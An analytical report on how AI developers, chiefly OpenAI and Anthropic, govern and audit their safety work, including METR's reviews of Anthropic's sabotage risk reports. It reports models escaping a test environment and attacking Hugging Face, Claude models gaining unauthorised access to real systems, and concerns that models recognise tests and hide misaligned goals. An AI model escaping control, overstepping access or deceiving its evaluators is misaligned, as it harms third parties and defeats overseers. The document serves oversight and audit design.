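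Outside raters have given developers low marks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates risk management, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% in mid-2025. Both sets of marks are a poor guide to the arrangements in the table because they cover much more than governance and predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's reorganisation.

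### Judging one's own safeguards

The executives who approve releases and the people who train and run the safeguards are first-line staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and lawyers, Anthropic's stress-testers and Google DeepMind's assurance testers do mostly second-line work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's governance documents assign nobody to the third line.

Many safety employees work in both of the first two lines. At OpenAI, Heidecke's work covered model alignment, a reward system for teaching models to follow rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. Preparedness both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, as Constantin notes, so a test that revealed a weak safeguard could have embarrassed the tester's own colleagues. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out the policy and then helps decide whether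 the result is good enough.

A safety team inside the research organisation can start work while a model is still in training, which is a serious argument for placing it there. According to WIRED, Chen told staff in the memo about the July reorganisation that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles were much shorter, and that this put greater demands on safety.

Staff close to the models can also run tests that nobody else can. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its closed training systems. It also checks during training how reliably its monitors can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Both tests require access to unreleased models and detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

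But this argument is about where testers should work, and it doesn't require them to report to the head of research. OpenAI could keep its testers beside the researchers and let someone outside research decide their pay and promotion, much as the regulator employs the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. This would be less convenient, since Glaese could no longer settle disputes between safety and research teams by telling both what to do. That might be an advantage for a board, because some of those disputes would have to go to someone more senior.

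### Reorganisations

OpenAI has closed or moved its safety teams several times:

- In May 2024 Jan Leike, the head of alignment, resigned. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, reported. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, which Leike had helped lead and which worked on controlling future models far more capable than people.
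- In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left, and OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team. Part of the work went to a new chief economist, and Brundage did not specify how the company was redeploying the other staff, according to Fortune (2024).
- In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other divisions, as Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, reported. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned that July.
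- In July 2026 the remaining safety teams moved under Glaese, and the disputed changes to Preparedness followed at the end of the month.

The first three teams did research or gave advice and had no formal role in approving releases. Closing them may have left OpenAI with less expertise and fewer awkward questions, but it did not remove a check on any particular model. Preparedness is different because its tests were part of the evidence for release decisions.

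OpenAI explained the change to its Preparedness team as "streamlining", according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The dispute over whether the team still exists may be partly about wording, because a spokesperson had already described the work as spread across several teams when an earlier head of Preparedness left the team in 2025. The latest head, Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February, also stayed at the company and now works on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

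Splitting the work by subject has a drawback because some risks fall under more than one subject. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was both a cybersecurity failure and a failure to keep control of the models. Leaders responsible for different risks could each see such a case as mainly someone else's responsibility, although Jain, who manages them all, is well placed to prevent this.

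These changes can also quickly make an audit out of date. A description of the reporting lines of OpenAI's safety teams written in June 2026 would have been out of date by August. Gomez and colleagues expect an audit of governance to stay valid for longer than an audit of a model, because companies seldom change who has authority over what. That is probably true of most companies.

Safety staff also leave without any reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that of roughly 30 people at the company who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI, about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had quit that April and described the others as individually giving up. This is one critic's count, and OpenAI may have hired other people for similar work. In the summer of 2026 the company lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year, and Sandhini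 Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Several commercial executives also left that year, so not every departure was about safety.

### Dismissals and resignations

The best-known early case was at Google, where Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been dismissed. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for breaking its conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

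Confidentiality was also the issue when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026. The company accused them of passing confidential information to an organisation that works on AI safety, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Every developer needs confidentiality rules, not least because some of its secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But when a developer dismisses someone for breaking those rules, outsiders can hardly ever check the claim, because they would need to see the confidential material.

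A safety researcher whose managers have rejected a warning, and who has no route to the board, must choose between dropping the matter and breaking confidentiality rules. An internal audit function would make this conflict less likely, because its members can report everything they find to the board, which is entitled to see even secret information. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at WorldCom, exposed the company's fraud by reporting it to the board's audit committee and did not have to leak anything.

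Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to employees who report breaches of its policy, and promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The second promise covers criticism, but probably not the disclosure of confidential test results. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the board's consent before executives dismiss or move the head of a safety team, whereas the auditing profession expects the board to authorise the removal of a chief audit executive.

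Even directors can come under pressure. Fortune reports that before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he had berated Helen Toner, one of the directors a worried employee would have needed to reach, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Employees who are unhappy with a company's safety work can also resign and explain why. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in September 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Shortly before leaving, Robinson described big daily changes at the company but was unsure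 whether they were coming quickly enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*.

This testimony deserves weight because Robinson saw a dozen releases from the inside. It also comes from a biased sample, since people who are content with their employer's safety work seldom resign and write essays about it. A resignation is less useful to the company than an internal report for finding problems, because it usually comes after the disputed decisions have been made and the company loses someone who knew where to look.

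### Shares and release dates

A safety employee who owns shares in the company may hesitate to report a problem even if no manager would mind. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI recently completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion that valued the company at $852 billion, and it is preparing a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. At the higher value, shares worth $2 million at the time of the buyback would be worth about $2.35 million, ignoring any new shares. An employee with those shares who finds a serious flaw shortly before the listing could miss out on that gain of roughly $350,000 if investors react badly. Few people would consciously hide a flaw for that amount, but it is easier to decide that an ambiguous result needs another month of study.

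Anthropic's policy bars an outside organisation from reviewing its risk reports if the organisation, its individual reviewers, or anyone above them in the reporting chain has a financial interest in the company. The policy does not apply this rule to the specialists who write the reports or the executives who approve them. A company that pays people partly in shares could hardly apply the rule to all its staff, but it could apply it to a few auditors and pay them more in cash.

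Release dates create a more constant pressure. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. A thorough set of safety tests that takes three weeks would fill about a fifth of that period. If the period were halved, the same tests would fill nearly two-fifths of it, and someone would ask whether all of them were necessary, even if nobody threatened the testers. With 110 days between releases, a developer that assesses its framework once a year would also release about three major models between assessments.

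Competition can change a developer's safety rules as well as the time available to follow them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but the 2026 rewrite dropped this commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That may be correct, but an employee who objects to a release can no longer point to the old commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, so executives can't make them on their own.

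Executives do sometimes choose to delay. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both decisions were expensive, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always decide the outcome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to early evidence that a coming model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. By then, the danger was public and the leadership wanted to act. A safety team's position matters most when the team wants to stop a release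 and the leadership does not. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but outsiders don't know how often it has.

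## What did internal reviewers add to Anthropic's risk reports?

Outsiders can rarely tell what an internal safety review found or whether it changed anything. They can learn more about the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports than about most. Since 2025, a team of Anthropic employees and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, have reviewed some of the same reports. METR has published what evidence it saw, what it criticised and how far Anthropic's revisions met its objections.

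### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice version of a report that its safety framework would require for more capable models. It covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, tamper with the results of safety research. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing.

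In the full report, Anthropic (2025) claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then considered nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and asked how far these claims and the company's safeguards ruled out each one.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to Bowman (2025) in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. METR, which has no financial relationship with Anthropic, reviewed the same report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it received the unredacted text, sample data from earlier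 tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also received a draft of the internal review.

The report changed a lot during review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it raises real doubt about a claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion. Bowman and colleagues credit both groups of reviewers with helping them rethink how a model could cause harm, but don't say what each group contributed.

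### What METR's questions uncovered

One correction clearly began when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Several concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If training discourages a model from writing down harmful intentions, their absence from the text is weaker evidence that the model has none.

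Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions, and adds that the work with METR sped up some changes in its practices.

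This counts against the view that insiders detect more. The Stress-Testing team worked at the company and had access to the same information, yet the mistake remained until an outsider asked about it. METR's advantage was probably its method, which was to request written confirmation using a checklist. People who think they know how their company trains its models have little reason to request this, whereas an outsider has to ask. An internal auditor could use the same checklist.

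The comparison is a little unfair to the internal reviewers, who may have corrected other mistakes before METR saw a draft, without any public record. Some evidence also suggests that insiders know things outsiders don't. In March 2026 METR recommended that people attack Anthropic's internal monitoring to look for weaknesses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that a METR staff member later did so and found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

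### Agreement on the risk, doubts about the argument

Both groups of reviewers accepted the pilot's conclusion and doubted parts of the case for it. Bowman says the internal reviewers disagreed with some of the authors' framings. METR had three significant objections:

- The authors relied too much on Opus 4's written reasoning. METR thought the model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad motive.
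- Opus 4 may have recognised some tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring than the authors believed.
- The authors did not explain how they had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of future models.

METR still considered the risk low, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had caused no serious trouble. But Anthropic designed the report so that it could apply the same reasoning to later models, and a weak step in the argument becomes a problem once a model is reliable enough to be dangerous.

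Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait for consensus. Their announcement does not list the concerns they rejected. The three objections above were still in METR's final review, so the authors had not resolved them to METR's satisfaction, but they may have either disagreed or run out of time. Internal auditors usually avoid this ambiguity by recording management's response next to each finding.

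### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the exercise in February 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review, and asked more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it again had more objections to the argument than to the conclusion.

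One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain". It worried that the model could tell when it was being tested, and pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also saw little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

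METR learned of some of the problems only through private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a hidden task. This was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. An automated check of Anthropic's training environments had also failed to run on 4% of them, but a basic human review of those environments removed most of METR's concern.

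After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It published reviews of both versions and recommends the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026). This is an improvement on the pilot, for which METR gave only the number of earlier issues. A reader who sees only the final review of a much-revised report can't tell how good the company's own process was before outsiders helped.

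### A survey of 16 employees

METR was harsher about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first published under the rewritten safety framework. METR reviewed the section on the risk that AI could automate research and development, which might dangerously speed up progress in AI and other fields. Anthropic rated this risk very low.

Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

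METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in this survey. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If everyone chose it, they could all have meant 1% or all 40%, and only the first would support a rating of "very low". The survey's title and introduction also said that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

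The follow-up was also flawed, because Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers. It missed anyone who had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely", so it could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people thought the threshold unlikely and one gave no direct answer. METR (2026) notes in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted that person as answering no.

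Anthropic had an internal review of this report as well, and shared it with METR on 6 March. The miscount was still in the report on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. The internal reviewers may have missed it or pointed it out without effect. Someone could have found it by comparing one sentence in the report with 16 survey responses. Auditors call this tracing a figure to its source, and it requires no knowledge of AI. Expert reviewers tend to concentrate on the difficult parts of an argument, which is a good reason to have someone else check the simple parts.

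METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research.

| Document | METR's view of the conclusion | Main weakness, according to METR | Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues |
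|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | Agreed | Too much reliance on the model's written reasoning and on tests it might recognise | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Agreed, helped by weeks of public use | Tests the model might recognise; little evidence to limit its abilities | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
| Automated research section, February 2026 | Agreed, but only with outside evidence | A flawed survey of 16 employees | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

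METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because, in both 2026 reviews, part of its confidence came from what had happened since the release. Nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release a model. If METR had reviewed the automated research section before release, it might well have disagreed.

### How reviewers checked the redactions

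Anthropic removes some passages from the public reports because they could help people misuse its models or because they are commercially sensitive. For the pilot, it showed the full text to the Stress-Testing team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked the internal and external reviewers to comment on the cuts.

METR examined the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the pilot's redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, because the conclusion partly depended on it. Anthropic added some detail. METR also confirmed that the public version marks every redaction, so readers know no other text was removed.

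The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property, though METR noted that one of these passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR also believed that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

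These checks cover only redacted text. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information that it gave METR privately but never put in the report. The section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence yet had no redactions for METR to comment on, so the number of redactions in a document is not a reliable measure of how much it leaves out.

For its April 2026 report on a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave the redacted text to the Stress-Testing team and other technical staff. It planned to give the text to some outside reviewers later.

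### Keeping up with new models

The pilot took about six months, and Anthropic published it five months after releasing Opus 4. Much of that time was spent finding out who at the company would notice if the model did something strange. Bowman expected later reports to take less time, and they did, but new models also came out more quickly.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released its February risk report and made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff, after what the model's system card calls "a successful alignment review". The report is meant to cover all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, but names Opus 4.6 as the most capable. A forum user, joanv, asked whether the report should have mentioned Mythos. Anthropic may have finished the analysis before the new model was ready, but a reviewer could still have asked for a list of every model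 in use on the day of publication.

METR's review of the automated research section came out on 8 May and does not apply to the newer model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been able to use for more than ten weeks by then.

In its next general risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In three of these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

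Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The pilot report's argument had relied partly on not having found any concerning incidents. METR had said this argument would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents. Internal and outside reviewers can both examine an argument closely and still be misled if the company has not noticed the relevant facts.

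The same applies to a lapse described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were off for eleven months, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological and chemical weapons. An internal audit of whether the filters were running would have been more useful than another expert opinion on the quality of the argument.

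According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised the sensible concern that Anthropic's training may have influenced the results of its alignment tests. But Claude is also the model being audited, and Anthropic trains it. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important automated checks, ideally with people verifying the results. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents.

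### How independent were the reviewers?

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk about an earlier version of the policy, the team's leader called the team a "second line of defense". Its comments only inform the decisions of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so it can argue for a delay but cannot impose one. The talk does not cover who appoints the team's leader or sets its members' pay, but presumably Anthropic's managers do, since the team's members are employees.

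The team also does its own safety research, which includes building models with deliberate flaws to study how they behave. This surely makes its members better reviewers. But the pilot report used tests on deliberately flawed models as evidence that Anthropic's methods could catch bad behaviour, so the team may have been judging research close to its own. METR thought the report overstated the strength of that evidence.

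METR's reviews could not have delayed the release of the models they covered, because those models were already out. Anthropic has since introduced a review before staff start using a new model widely. Mowshowitz reports that for "Model 2", the unreleased model in the August report, this review was much shorter than a full one and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. A review at this stage can still change a decision, but discussions leave an auditor less to examine than a written critique does.

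The internal and outside reviews were also not separate, since METR received the internal review in draft for all three documents. This probably improved METR's work, because it could start from weaknesses that insiders had already found. It also makes the agreement between the two less informative, and prevents a useful calculation. When two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many problems exist:

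total problems ≈ (problems found by A × problems found by B) ÷ problems found by both

Suppose the internal reviewers found 12 problems, METR found 9, and 6 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 12 × 9 ÷ 6 = 18. Together they would have found 15, so about three would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because a problem that is hard for one reviewer to find is often hard for the other. If METR has read the internal list first, the overlap means very little. METR could avoid this by writing its own list before reading the internal review.

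Anthropic had some control over what METR published. Under a confidentiality agreement, it checked the pilot review for sensitive information and made no changes. For both 2026 reviews, it also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to limit to a right to redact in future. METR rephrased one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic did not veto either review, even though one called its evidence inadequate, but readers would not necessarily know if it had blocked another review.

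METR had more freedom in a separate project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which it made its own assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR (2026), the companies decided which parts of their unpublished evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

When METR published the pilot review, it warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. METR had tried to check some of Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was false, interviewing one employee at random would miss the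 problem 90% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 35% of the time.

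## How could an AI developer set up an internal audit function?

METR interviewed only one employee before it published its first review of Anthropic's work. An internal auditor would not have to wait for volunteers, because the auditing profession expects a company to give its auditors access to the staff and records they need. Schuett thinks every developer of the most advanced AI should have an internal audit function, but in 2024 could not find one that did.

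Anthropic now has a head of internal audit. Part of this person's team handles compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts, according to Anthropic's job advertisement *Head of IT SOX*. The job covers controls on the computer systems behind the accounts. The advertisement doesn't mention the company's safety framework, though other members of the team may work on it. The advertisement dates from before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

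So a developer may already employ people who know how to test a control and report to an audit committee. It would still have to give them a mandate to examine safety and find them colleagues who understand the models. It should also separate designing controls from testing them more strictly. The person in the advertised job does both, which may be practical for a company preparing to list its shares. But a safety auditor who had designed the checklist for releasing a model could not credibly tell the board that the checklist works.

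### What auditors could add

Schuett expects auditors to find weaknesses in risk management that the people responsible have overlooked or would rather not see. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, can mislead a company in several ways:

- Staff may never test for a particular capability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
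- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would help executives judge how far to trust them.
- People who built a model may interpret its results too generously. Auditors could attend the discussions and challenge them.
- A model may behave well only because it is pretending. Auditors with the right skills could test for this themselves.

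Most audit functions would not go as far as the last suggestion, because auditors who run their own tests for deception need someone else to check that work. It may be better for them to check whether the safety staff ran such tests properly, and to hire an outsider to repeat a few.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. If the framework can delay a release, the staff who apply it have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. They may follow the procedure only superficially, and an auditor is more likely to notice this by attending meetings and questioning people than by reading the completed forms.

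Audits would delay releases, as Schuett admits. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and auditors might have found flaws in the methods that took weeks or months more to fix. Schuett replies that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, but this is weak evidence for the value of safety audits because the mistakes were embarrassing product errors. A better reply is that most audits needn't hold up a release. Auditors can examine how the company handled its last release while the engineers prepare the next one, so their findings would be in time to help with the next model, though too late for the last.

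Internal audit can also keep the board better informed. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release and Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy, but directors can't use these powers well if they hear only from executives who want the release. But executives may capture the auditors as well, and studies of other companies suggest that a formal reporting line does little to stop them. Schuett proposes having outside auditors too. A developer can also make capture harder by protecting the internal auditors' jobs and budget.

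Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive whistleblowers' concerns, although this is not a typical part of their job. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. An auditor could take the concern to the board without any secrets leaving the company. But if only three people knew about the test results, the head of research could guess who had talked. The auditors could make this harder by opening a wider audit of the team's tests and finding the results in its records.

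An internal audit function needs people who understand both auditing and AI, and Schuett thinks there are few of them. A developer could train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends a mix of both. An experienced auditor who knows little about AI can trace an approval, compare dates or recount a survey, but it takes an AI specialist to recognise that the testers used a weak method and so underestimated what a model can do.

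### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels. For the risk that criminals use a model to attack computer networks, a model-level audit would check whether the company's tests accurately measure the model's hacking ability and whether its filters block dangerous requests. A system-level audit would check whether the company notices and stops attackers who get past the filters. A governance-level audit would check who approved the release, what they knew, and whether anyone overrode an objection.

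Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits high on cost, on disruption and on how quickly the findings go out of date. They rate system-level audits medium on all three and governance-level audits low. These ratings are judgements supported by arguments and examples rather than measurements, so a developer should treat them as a starting point and record what its first audits cost.

Model-level audits examine the danger most directly, but they are the hardest to do independently, because few people understand the tests and many of those people helped write them. Governance-level audits are easier to do independently, since an ordinary auditor can read minutes and follow approvals. However, auditors may find good paperwork for a control that doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident procedures but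 failed to fix a known weakness, which hackers exploited in 2017.

For this reason, every governance-level audit should include at least one technical check. Among other checks, Gomez and colleagues propose comparing the digital fingerprint of the model that the safety staff tested with that of the model customers use. If they differ, the company has released a model that nobody tested in that form. They also propose asking for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. A company that can't produce one may never have had a dangerous model, or its framework may have no effect.

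Auditors can't examine everything, so they rank risks by likelihood and impact and start with those that remain greatest despite existing safeguards. The sample plan in the paper allots 100 days to tests of hacking ability, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. If these are days of one person's work, the three audits would take one auditor more than a working year.

### Who does the work

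In-house auditors get to know the company well, can follow a repair over several months, and work inside its security systems. Outside firms have established methods and can start sooner, but they know less about how the company works, and sensitive information may have to leave the company. A developer can also combine the two. Gomez and colleagues rate the risk to independence as medium for an in-house team and low for the other arrangements, partly because outsiders may see an in-house audit as the company judging its own work.

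The low rating for outside firms assumes a good contract. A firm that earns much of its income from one developer, or hopes to sell it consulting work, has a financial reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any single client and keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. Being outsiders also gives specialists little independence if the head of research chooses them to check the research teams' tests.

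Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because they think this arrangement gives a developer the most flexibility as its models improve. The chief audit executive could see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only the answers they need. The arrangement should also help with detection, because it combines the executive's knowledge of the company with the specialists' rare technical skills.

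However, it makes one person a gatekeeper. A chief audit executive who wants to please management could choose undemanding specialists or show them only reassuring evidence. Even an honest one might pass on a wrong answer. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's first review of Anthropic as a model for this kind of work. In that review, Anthropic's first answer about its training methods was unreliable, which emerged only because METR asked for details. Specialists should therefore be able to question staff directly, and to tell the audit committee if the chief audit executive refuses them evidence.

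A developer can change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018, later shared it with an outside firm, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

### How often, and with what access

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. If a control fails at a random moment between annual audits, the failure will last about six months on average before auditors check that control again. With quarterly audits, it would last about six weeks. But engineers would have to answer the auditors' questions four times as often, and in many cases these engineers also maintain the safeguards.

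Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, and carrying out unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks, after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They also say an AI developer should update its audit plan at least quarterly. A plan written in the summer of 2025, for example, would have needed revising by November. In August, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it had found a campaign in which the AI did most of the work.

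Automated checks can run all the time. When Anthropic left some of its bioweapon filters off for eleven months, a program that sent a forbidden request through every channel each day could have detected the problem on the first day. Such checks greatly improve detection and create little work for the engineers. But if the safety team comes to rely on the auditors' program to detect failures, the auditors will be running one of the company's controls, and someone else will need to audit that control.

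How much auditors can detect also depends on the evidence they can see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts this evidence into four kinds, which Gomez and colleagues adopt. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes written instructions and system documents. Operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people do. Technical evidence includes logs, test results and the model itself. Without operational or technical evidence, auditors can confirm that a sensible procedure exists but not that anyone follows it.

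Some of this material would be dangerous if it leaked, especially the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors examine it in a clean room, on computers with no outside connection and no way to copy files. When OpenAI let the research organisation Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two models, it instead limited the period of access and the number of queries.

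Staff can also use security as a pretext to keep auditors away from something embarrassing. The company should record every refusal of access, including the name of the person who refused, and send the list to the audit committee. If the auditors still have too little evidence, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, which is a weaker statement than a normal audit opinion.

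### A worked audit

A dispute over an OpenAI release shows what an audit of a safety framework might have to settle. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the watchdog group The Midas Project, OpenAI's framework should then have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developer or works against it.

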